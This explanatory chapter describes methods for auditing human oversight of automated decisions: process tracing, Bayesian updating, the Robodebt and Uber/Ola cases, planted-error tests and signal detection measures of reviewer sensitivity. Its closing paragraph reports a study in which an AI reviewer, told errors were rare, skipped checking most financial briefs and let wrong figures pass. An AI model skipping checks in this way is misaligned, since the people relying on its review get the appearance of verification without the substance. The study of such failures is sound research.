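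Psychologists have several ways to record how a person makes a decision. In a think-aloud study, she says whatever goes through her mind as she works. Eye tracking records where she looks and for how long. Mouse tracking records how she moves the cursor, which may drift towards "accept" before turning to "reject". Other studies hide each piece of information behind a box on the screen, and the software records which boxes she clicks to open and in what order.

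The order in which caseworkers read the evidence and the recommendation can distinguish reviews that otherwise look the same. Suppose two caseworkers each spend six minutes on a claim, open the payslips and accept the system's recommendation to refuse it. One reads the payslips before looking at the recommendation, while the other looks at the recommendation first, finds the one payslip that supports it and stops reading. The second caseworker may have wanted only a reason to agree, or she may have been checking the fact that mattered most. The auditor can find out more by watching what she does when a payslip contradicts the recommendation.

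All of these methods can change the decision they record. A caseworker who has to talk may read more carefully than usual, or lose her place. Asking her to explain her thoughts is likely to interfere more than asking her to voice them, because she may start looking for reasons she wouldn't otherwise need. Having to click boxes makes reading take more effort, so she may read less. To check for such effects, the auditor can have her decide some similar cases silently, then compare the decisions and the times. Eye tracking has a different weakness, since she can look at a payslip for ten seconds without taking it in.

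If software selects or summarises the evidence, the auditor has to start before the caseworker opens the case. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that people can keep the power to sign off on decisions while control moves to whoever filters the records and drafts the options. Niu compares this to Tang dynasty China, where court officials who began as messengers gained power by deciding which reports reached the emperor first. A caseworker who reads every word of an AI summary may still be judging only what the summary includes. The auditor therefore also needs the original file, to see what the caseworker had no chance to consider.

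### Four tests for a past decision

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines process tracing, a method used by political scientists, as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, which investigators choose and analyse in light of their hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if one explanation predicts it better than another.

Suppose a benefits system recommended refusing a claim, and a caseworker agreed. Perhaps her judgement decided the case, meaning that she would have refused the claim whatever the system recommended. Or perhaps the recommendation decided it, and she would have approved the claim if the system had said so. Collier describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much it matters whether an explanation passes or fails:

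- A **straw in the wind** slightly favours one explanation. The caseworker spent twelve minutes on the claim, which is a little likelier if she was weighing the evidence.
- A **hoop test** is one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention. If her judgement decided the case, she must have learned the facts somehow, so she should have opened the file. Passing proves little, because people also open files and then defer to the system.
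- A **smoking gun** strongly supports an explanation if the auditor finds it, but its absence means little. The caseworker wrote a note giving her reasons for refusal before the recommendation appeared. Many careful caseworkers never write such notes.
- A **doubly decisive** test supports one explanation and eliminates the other. Because of a software fault, the screen recommended approval for an hour before correcting itself to refusal. If the caseworker had already chosen refusal, her judgement decided the case. If she switched from approval to refusal after the correction without reading anything new, the recommendation did.

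Auditors will seldom find such a fault. BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available in practice. Collier writes that investigators can sometimes get the same result by combining several tests.

The same evidence can belong to different tests, depending on what the investigator already knows. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which one murder suspect is a timid man and the killer struck a savage blow. An investigator who believes that timid people never strike such blows will treat this as a failed hoop test and drop the suspect. One who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as only a straw in the wind. In a benefits office, an unopened file is strong evidence against the caseworker only if the caseworker could not have learned the facts elsewhere, such as from a summary page. The auditor needs to learn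 how the office works before deciding how much weight to give a clue.

### How much a piece of evidence should change the auditor's mind

The four tests are easier to compare with numbers. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that an explanation is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if judgement decided ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

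Suppose the auditor starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the caseworker's judgement decided the case. The auditor then finds a note in which the caseworker explained her reasoning before the recommendation appeared. The auditor considers such a note ten times as likely if her judgement decided the case as if it did not. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

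Suppose instead that the log shows she never opened the file, which is ten times more likely if her judgement did *not* decide the case. The odds that it did are now 1 × 1/10, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1/11, or about 9%.

The table below works through all four tests, starting each at even odds. The chances in the second and third columns are invented, but they give the note and the unopened file the same factor of ten.

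| Evidence | Chance if judgement decided | Chance if it did not | Probability that judgement decided, if the evidence is there | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent at least twelve minutes (straw in the wind) | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Opened the file (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Wrote a reasoned note first (smoking gun) | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| Chose refusal while the screen said approve (doubly decisive) | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

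Opening the file raises the probability only to 66%, but not opening it lowers the probability to 9%. A note, by contrast, changes the probability a lot if it is found and only a little if it isn't.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the auditor estimates from interviews and logs that judgement decides only one case in five at this office, the starting odds should be 1 to 4. The note then raises them to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%.

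An auditor can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence. Five straws in the wind that each favour judgement by 1.5 to 1 raise even odds to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. But time spent, pages opened and distance scrolled are hardly independent. A caseworker who reads the file will score higher on all three, so multiplying their ratios would count the same reading three times.

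Evidence that seems to fit an explanation can count against it. Suppose a case record contains a fluent paragraph of reasons, which the caseworker added after seeing the software's recommendation. Suppose also that such paragraphs appear in 40% of cases decided by the caseworker's own judgement, but in 80% of other cases, because the software drafts one whenever someone clicks "accept". Finding the paragraph then lowers the probability that the caseworker's judgement decided the case from 50% to 33%.

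Political scientists disagree about whether to use numbers like these. Critics say the figures are usually guesses and make the conclusion look more precise than it is. Defenders reply that anyone who calls a clue strong is already guessing, and that writing the guess down lets other people challenge it. An auditor can partly satisfy both sides by reporting a range. If the note is between five and twenty times more likely when judgement decides a case, the resulting probability is between 83% and 95%.

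### Following an objection to a change

To trace revision, the auditor follows an objection through five steps:

1. **Complaint.** Who objected, when, and in what words?
2. **Owner.** Which named person received the objection and had to answer it?
3. **Decision.** What did that person or a committee decide, and why?
4. **Change.** What did the rule, threshold or model look like before and after?
5. **Effect.** Do later cases like the original one now turn out differently?

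The auditor records the last step for which there is evidence and what happened next. "The complaint reached the team that owns the model on 4 March, and nobody replied" is a more useful finding than "the feedback process is weak", because the office can see what to fix.

Offices often stop checking after the fourth step. Suppose an office lowers a threshold because it wrongly excludes part-time workers, but refusals of part-time applicants fall only from 60 in every 100 to 58. Another rule may be excluding the same people.

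A complaint may also precede a change without causing it, because the provider might have planned the new threshold months earlier. The four tests apply here too. One hoop test is whether the complaint reached the decision-makers before they decided. Minutes that cite the complaint as the reason for the change would be smoking-gun evidence.

Auditors should trace complaints forward to learn where objections stop, and trace recent changes backward to learn whose requests succeed. They may find that every change began with a manager or the provider. An auditor who looked only at successful changes would overestimate how much influence complaints have.

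### The Participation Ledger

Few organisations keep records that would make such a trace easy. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger, a shared record that links what members of the public contribute to what developers change. Each change must cite the contributions that prompted it and come with a test that people can rerun on later versions.

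In Mushkani's invented example, residents at a planning workshop use an AI image generator to picture a waterfront promenade, and notice that the images leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the prompt and the residents' reasoning, along with the terms on which others may reuse them. The developers then change the prompt template and add a rule that requires ramps and continuous paths. They link the change to a test, which consists of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide that the participants wrote. The first version of the model passes the test. A later version fails it, so a community representative pauses the image generator until the developers fix the problem.

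The repeatable test is the most useful part for an auditor because it provides evidence of the fifth step, the effect on later cases. Repeating it also shows when a later update has undone a change, which a one-off check would miss.

Mushkani looked for similar links in the public documents of four urban planning projects that had involved residents through workshops, interviews or ratings. Three described in general terms how contributions shaped the system, and the fourth didn't specify any links. None documented a full chain from a particular contribution to a particular change. Mushkani co-wrote papers on three of these projects, and so is unlikely to have chosen them to make participation look bad. The project teams may have kept better records internally.

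No public body had used the ledger in a live system when Mushkani published the proposal. The ledger's main weakness is that developers could leave out an awkward complaint. They could also credit a complaint with a change they were going to make anyway. The design makes later tampering detectable and lets community representatives co-sign changes, but it can't force anyone to record a complaint. An auditor should therefore ask complainants for their own copies and check whether each complaint appears in the ledger.

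Even a complete ledger can only record the influence that people have. An objection to Ofqual's 2020 grading algorithm could reach the regulator's advisory group but would stop at the third step, because the group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS adds that the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, and that Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual abandoned the algorithm's grades within a week of publishing the A-level results, after public protests. An auditor tracing that change back would find that it came from outside every formal channel.

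### Robodebt: who objected and where the objections stopped

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the most thoroughly reconstructed failures of an automated system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) re-examined the conduct of six people the inquiry had referred to it.

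The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, divided evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The scheme would average her earnings over 26 fortnights and infer that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income. She would get a debt notice unless she could prove otherwise, which sometimes required payslips from five years earlier.

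Staff saw legal problems with the robodebt scheme before it began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many of their objections in chronological order. In November 2014, David Mason, a policy official at the Department of Social Services, wrote that the proposed income averaging did not comply with legislation, which requires staff to assess employment income fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015, a colleague told the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, that Social Services did not support it and that it was probably unlawful.

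The table combines Macdonald's list with the findings of the two commissions:

| Date | Objection | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 to January 2015 | Social Services officials say that averaging conflicts with the law | The proposal that a Cabinet committee approves in March 2015 does not mention averaging |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells her supervisor and a help desk that staff are raising debts that don't exist | Briefings to the minister that year leave out staff concerns |
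| Early 2017 | Taylor writes to the head of Human Services | The scheme continues, and she resigns in July |
| January to April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates | Social Services misleads the Ombudsman, who finds the scheme consistent with the law |
| July 2017 | A barrister argues at a conference that averaging is unlawful | A government lawyer passes a summary to the head of Human Services, and the scheme continues |
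| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone can't establish a debt | The government stops raising debts on that basis |

Taylor objected, writing, "We are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists." She understood the system well and raised the problem with people who could have acted, but she had no power to revise the system herself.

Decision-makers may have changed nothing because they did not know about the problem. Mason's email is smoking-gun evidence against this for Social Services, since he wrote it before the scheme existed. The January email shows that Human Services had heard the objection too. But according to SBS, the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, observed that Social Services had legal advice on data matching and had not given it to Human Services. Ministers on the Cabinet committee read in a proposal that there would be "no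 change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". An auditor would therefore need to record separately who had heard the objection, who had the legal advice and who had only the proposal.

Another explanation is that officials knew about the errors but cared more about other things. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a set of passages from the inquiry's report reprinted by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, describes managers who measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but the department went ahead. In January 2017, after a staff member told a journalist that the system was producing false debts, the department dismissed the claims as incorrect while introducing a manual check to deal with known errors. The inquiry took the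 check as tacit confirmation that some of the staff member's concerns were valid, so the department's actions were better evidence of what it knew than its statements to the press.

The commissions' findings about Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, show how hard it is to establish what someone intended. The royal commission found that he had helped to write the proposal to Cabinet and did nothing to ensure that it mentioned averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had deliberately misled Social Services officials about this, which it classed as serious corrupt conduct. But it was not satisfied that he intended to mislead the Cabinet committee, because by then colleagues might have persuaded him that the scheme did not need new legislation. The missing reference to averaging is consistent with either an intent to mislead the committee or a belief that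 no new legislation was needed.

The anti-corruption commission also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It concluded that she left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply, and that the second reply wrongly presented it as advice on a different proposal. According to Macdonald, Wilson had herself raised concerns about averaging in January 2015. An auditor who read her email about those concerns and looked no further would have counted her only as an objector.

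The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because it had relied partly on evidence they gave to its own investigation, which a criminal court could not use against them. It reached its findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Auditors also have to match the standard of proof to the finding. A probability of 91% may be enough to report that a recommendation probably decided a case, but an auditor who accused caseworkers of negligence on that basis would wrongly accuse about one in eleven of them.

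Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make future objections easier to trace. It called for managers to review and respond to feedback from front-line staff, for the Ombudsman to keep a log of communications with departments under investigation, and for departments to finish draft legal advice within three months or document why they had not. Someone could then notice at the time that an objection had gone unanswered, because the reply or record would be missing.

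### Uber, Ola and the symbolic review

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether people or software had ended several drivers' work for Uber. European data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these decisions. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without personal contact, which cost them much of their income. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber called the closures final.

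The court rejected Uber's argument. It found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Like an auditor tracing a decision, the court accepted that a human step existed and considered whether that step had made any difference.

A reviewer could identify some kinds of fraud from trip records alone, so the lack of personal contact is not conclusive. But a reviewer who never spoke to a driver was unlikely to learn of any innocent explanation the driver had. Better evidence of real review would include notes that weigh a driver's explanation, or cases in which reviewers cleared drivers the software had flagged. An auditor can ask any organisation that relies on human review to produce such cases.

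The court ruled on the same day in a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, the drivers had asked for information about automated decisions, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way Ola allocated journeys. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports that the companies used such scores and profiles in automated decisions about work and pay, and that the court rejected their argument that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Drivers need this information to trace a decision for themselves. Without the score, a driver who earns less in June than in May can't tell whether demand fell or the software had begun to rate him as a fraud risk.

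In April, the appeal court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind its decisions and their relative weight, but in October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. The drivers' union that supported the case put the penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. An auditor who stopped at the April ruling and recorded a successful challenge would have missed Uber's failure to comply.

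### Hindsight, missing records and selected cases

Once investigators know how a case ended, the early warnings look obvious. Someone who knows that Robodebt was unlawful will pick out Mason's email at once, but the officials who received it were also reading hundreds of others. Collier warns that researchers may overstate how neatly their findings fit what they knew beforehand. Auditors can guard against this by writing down, before they open the file, what evidence each explanation predicts. They can also reconstruct what each person had received by a given date, and have a colleague who doesn't know the outcome assess the documents. Looking at projects that turned out well also helps. If their files contain just as many alarming emails, such emails are a poor guide to which projects will fail.

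Auditors need to interpret missing records as carefully as surviving ones. The lack of an email means little at an office where caseworkers report faults by phone, but a lot at one that requires every complaint in writing and keeps them all. Staff may also stay silent out of fear. Macdonald notes that some public servants told the royal commission anonymously that they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some had left the public service. Surviving accounts can also conflict on simple facts. Macdonald dates Taylor's email to the head of her department to February 2017, while The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* dates it to January. An auditor would settle the date by finding the email.

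The best-documented cases are also unusual. Niu notes that failures of accountability leave traceable records mainly when they become public controversies. Niu therefore uses these cases to illustrate how things go wrong, rather than as a representative sample. Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This could be because their systems fail less often or because their officials are better at dealing with failures out of sight, and the figures can't distinguish the two.

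An auditor inside an organisation can reduce this problem by tracing randomly chosen complaints as well as the notorious ones. If none of ten random complaints succeeded, the formula for sampling oral examinations gives the auditor good reason to think that fewer than a quarter of all complaints do. If seven of the ten stopped at the same inbox because nobody answered it, the auditor would also know to look there first.

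## Tests with planted errors and stop drills

Tracing a past decision can show whether a caseworker's judgement settled it. But if the system was right, the auditor still doesn't know what the caseworker would have done had it been wrong. The most direct way to find out is a planted-error test, in which the auditor puts known mistakes among a reviewer's ordinary cases and counts how many the reviewer catches. In a stop drill, someone halts the system and the auditor records what happens next.

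Tests with planted errors and stop drills go further than a checklist with an item such as "There is a stop button", an example from Langer, Lazar and Baum. But they cost more, because they need people trained in psychology or a related field. A result from one workplace may also not hold in another. It is unclear how often to repeat the tests and drills, for example whether to do so after an update or a change of staff.

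### How to plant errors

Suppose the auditor wants to test caseworkers who accept or reject a benefits system's recommendations. The test has seven steps:

1. Choose realistic errors. Successful appeals and old fault reports are good sources. The set should include wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, obvious mistakes and subtle ones, and omissions, such as a recommendation that ignores a disability the claimant reported.
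2. Check that each error really is one. Two experienced caseworkers who aren't taking part decide the case from the file, without seeing the recommendation. The file has to contain what a careful reviewer would need to catch the mistake.
3. Insert the errors among ordinary cases, at random positions and at a low rate, with nothing in the format that gives them away.
4. Block any real harm. The auditor uses invented claimants and a hidden marker that makes the software hold back every payment, letter and debt notice. Someone tests this block before the first case goes in and stays on call in case one escapes.
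5. Record what the reviewer noticed separately from what she did about it.
6. Recheck the overrides of real cases, to count how often reviewers rejected a correct output. Accepted cases can't contain this kind of mistake.
7. Debrief the staff, if possible on the same day.

The fifth step matters most to an agency audit. Suppose the auditor plants 40 errors. Reviewers notice 32 and override 24, but a team leader reverses four of the overrides, so only 20 take effect. The eight unnoticed errors may point to weak understanding or too little time. The eight that reviewers noticed but accepted, and the four reversals, point to weak refusal. An office that knew only that 20 errors got through might send everyone on a training course, which would not stop the team leader from reversing overrides.

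The auditor has to question reviewers to learn which errors they noticed but accepted. It is better to ask "Did anything bother you about this case?" before revealing the mistake, since few people will admit to having missed something once they can see it. Unnoticed errors also have different causes. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some people made only generic checks, some ran tests that could not have exposed the hidden mistake, and some misread evidence of it.

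### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has used planted errors for decades. Software in the X-ray machine projects a fictional weapon into the image of a real passenger's cabin bag. If the screener raises the alarm, a message says the weapon was a test image. If she doesn't react in time, a message says she missed one. She also gets a message if she raises the alarm when no image was projected, so she knows that whatever she saw is really in the bag.

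Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American version with a library of nearly 2,400 images of guns, knives and bombs. After a miss, the machine stopped the conveyor belt and prompted the screener to search the bag. The weapon existed only on the screen, so a miss put nobody in danger, and the screener got feedback within seconds.

The FAA wanted to link the machines to a central data centre, but collecting the results proved difficult. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO) covering 2009 to 2014, found that airports' reporting was incomplete because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading, as quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. An office that plans to plant errors all year should therefore decide at the start who will collect the results and check that they arrive.

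Projection tests only the person at the screen. American authorities also send role players through checkpoints with prohibited items, which tests the bag search and the other steps that should follow an alarm. GAO lists annual proficiency reviews as a third check.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A reviewer who rejects every output will catch every planted error, so the share she catches is not enough to judge her by. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In an audit, the signal is a wrong or unfair output. Two proportions describe the reviewer's performance:

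- the hit rate H, the share of wrong outputs that she rejects;
- the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the amount varies in both groups, following two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects an output when her suspicion passes some threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

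d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. With H = 60% and F = 1%,

d′ = 0.25 − (−2.33) = 2.58, or about 2.6.

If H and F are equal, d′ is zero, because the reviewer is no more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one. In the earlier example about override rates, the reviewers who overrode 3.95% of cases at random have a d′ of zero, while those who read the cases and had the same override rate have a d′ of 2.6.

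Response bias describes where the reviewer sets her threshold. A common measure is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], which is positive if she is reluctant to reject outputs and negative if she is quick to. Two reviewers can be equally good at telling right from wrong and still behave very differently. The table assumes 10,000 cases, of which 500 are wrong:

| | Reluctant reviewer | Neutral reviewer |
|---|---|---|
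| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | 60% and 1% | 90% and 10% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Response bias c | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 300 | 450 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 95 | 950 |

Catching 150 more mistakes may justify 855 extra checks if a rejected output goes to a second caseworker, but the neutral reviewer does more harm than good if the rejection is final.

The distinction helps the auditor work out what to fix. Low sensitivity suggests that reviewers lack information, training or time. A strong reluctance to reject suggests that something discourages them, such as a target like NaviHealth's. Lifting the target might lower c without changing d′. But reluctance can have other causes, including a long run of correct outputs, so the auditor should compare it with what staff say in interviews.

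The formula fails when a reviewer catches all of the errors or none of them, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to the number caught and one case to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%.

Planted errors can also show how much a second reviewer adds. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their misses are independent, 16% (40% × 40%) get past both, so the pair catches 84%. If the second person can see that the first has approved the match, the pair may do little better than one person.

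### How many errors to plant

If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the hit rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. Even if the false-alarm rate is known to be 1%, d′ could range from 2.2 to 3.0. If reviewers caught 240 of 400, the confidence interval for the hit rate would narrow to 55% to 65%.

Results for individuals are much less certain. Suppose ten equally good reviewers each get four of the 40 errors and have a 60% chance of catching each one. Each reviewer has an 18% chance of catching no more than one, so about two of the ten will look incompetent through bad luck. Research on airport screeners suggests that projection results reliably measure one person's performance only after about 100 images, and only if the images are hard enough. Most audits will plant far fewer errors per person, so they should report results for the group.

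Planting errors at a low rate also takes time. At one error per 200 cases, a test with 40 errors requires 8,000 cases. Ten caseworkers who each decide 90 cases a day would take about nine working days to finish them.

### Radiologists and a purported AI

Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked, using standard categories. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

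| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages. It counts a hit only when a radiologist replaced a wrong suggestion with the right category. A radiologist who chose another wrong category instead also noticed something, so true sensitivity may be higher. The inexperienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they departed from right ones, and they were the most easily drawn towards a category that was too high. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

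The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and had a high error rate. Radiologists also did not read the same mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the 12 may have been hard to read anyway. An auditor can fill that gap by having reviewers judge the same cases twice, once with the system and once without. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between two such rounds so that radiologists would not remember the first.

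### Recruiters, lenders and discriminatory advice

Following a bad system too readily is only one way oversight can fail. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants by adding up as many sums as they could in five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants, and their pay depended on how well the person they picked had done.

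One group decided without AI grades. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

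Yet Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. The researchers call this algorithm aversion. A high override rate in such an office should not reassure an auditor, because people who reject discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice have almost no sensitivity to discrimination, however often they override.

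The experiment is a limited test of overseers because the stakes were a few euros and no single grade from the generic AI was clearly an error that someone could catch, as a radiologist can catch a missed tumour. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for better guidance on when to override and said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

To test for unfairness, an auditor has to plant a pattern. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how University of Washington researchers did this. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified but had names and affiliations that signalled different races. Participants chose first without advice, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. A consistent preference for one race under biased advice, but not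 under neutral advice, showed the system's influence. An auditor could plant matched pairs of claims in the same way, but would need many of them, because one odd choice doesn't establish a pattern.

### Programmers and scientists who oversee AI agents

AI agents produce work that is harder to check than a category or a grade. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed the hidden mistake 75% of the time in a billing task and 8% of the time in another. An audit that used only the billing task would have made these programmers look much more vigilant than they were.

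Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, so an auditor shouldn't assume that someone who has stopped typing isn't paying attention.

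Figures on how often people catch errors that nobody planted are rarer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three scientific experiments that a human ran with a team of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These figures leave out errors that nobody noticed, so the true shares are probably lower. The agents also caught many errors themselves, often by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether results made physical sense. Most corrections involved two or more participants. An auditor of a team like this should plant errors for the whole team to find, and should record which members find each one.

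### Planted errors and natural ones

Mistakes that an auditor plants may be easier to spot than the system's own. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 programming students in New Zealand whose AI assistant sometimes wrote faulty code and sometimes had a bug inserted into a correct answer. When the first bug a student met was inserted, the student's next move resolved it 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a natural bug. When students corrected the code themselves, they changed a median of 4 characters for inserted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

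Pădurean and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of difficulty. They inserted bugs only where the AI had already solved the problem, whereas many natural bugs arose because the student described the task badly. The platform also told students when their code failed a test, so the figures measure repair more than detection.

A closer comparison used AI models as reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) gave 12 models computer-chip designs containing either a real bug written by an AI or a planted one. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. They wrongly rejected about 22% and 21% of the correct designs, respectively, so a test with planted bugs would have put their d′ at 2.9 instead of 2.4. A planted bug often changes a single symbol, while a real one is part of AI-generated code that looks right.

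Several other recent studies of planted errors also tested AI reviewers. Their hit rates say nothing directly about people, but they do expose problems in designing a test:

- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, so a test without omissions may flatter reviewers. Litvak did not count false alarms, which rules out calculating d′.
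- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant, and most systems caught more of the blatant ones. A hit rate means little unless the auditor also reports how hard the errors were.
- *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even when the reviewer had found a genuine mistake that was there all along. In an office, this rule would penalise the most careful caseworkers, which is why experts need to recheck the overrides.

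*RTLReviewBench* also shows why the errors themselves need checking. Most models missed 30% to 50% of one set of bugs, which looked like a blind spot until the researchers audited the simulations that decided what counted as a bug.

The best protection is to plant the system's own past mistakes, with names and details changed. This leaves out mistakes that nobody has discovered, so a high hit rate is weaker evidence than a low one. If reviewers miss half of the fairly obvious errors, they probably miss at least half of the subtle ones.

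### Rare errors and staff who expect a test

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. A test in which a third of the outputs are wrong may therefore overestimate the share of errors reviewers catch in a system that is wrong 1% of the time. Planting errors at a low rate keeps the test closer to ordinary work but makes the audit longer.

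Alertness after a mistake may also fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is rough at best, but the difference is a good reason to space planted errors well apart and keep them away from known system failures.

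Staff also learn from the test. After the programmers in that experiment saw their first results, the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The first round is therefore the better estimate of how people work when nobody has warned them. Airports avoid this problem by never ending the test. Screeners always know that a weapon may be fictional, so their results show how they normally work. A benefits office that plants errors for two weeks and then stops can't assume that its caseworkers will stay as alert as they were in the second week.

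Reviewers may also check less when they are told a system is reliable. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true error rate. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. Lijo says this is not evidence about people, but an auditor could try the same comparison with human reviewers, or at least note any claims about accuracy in the training slides.

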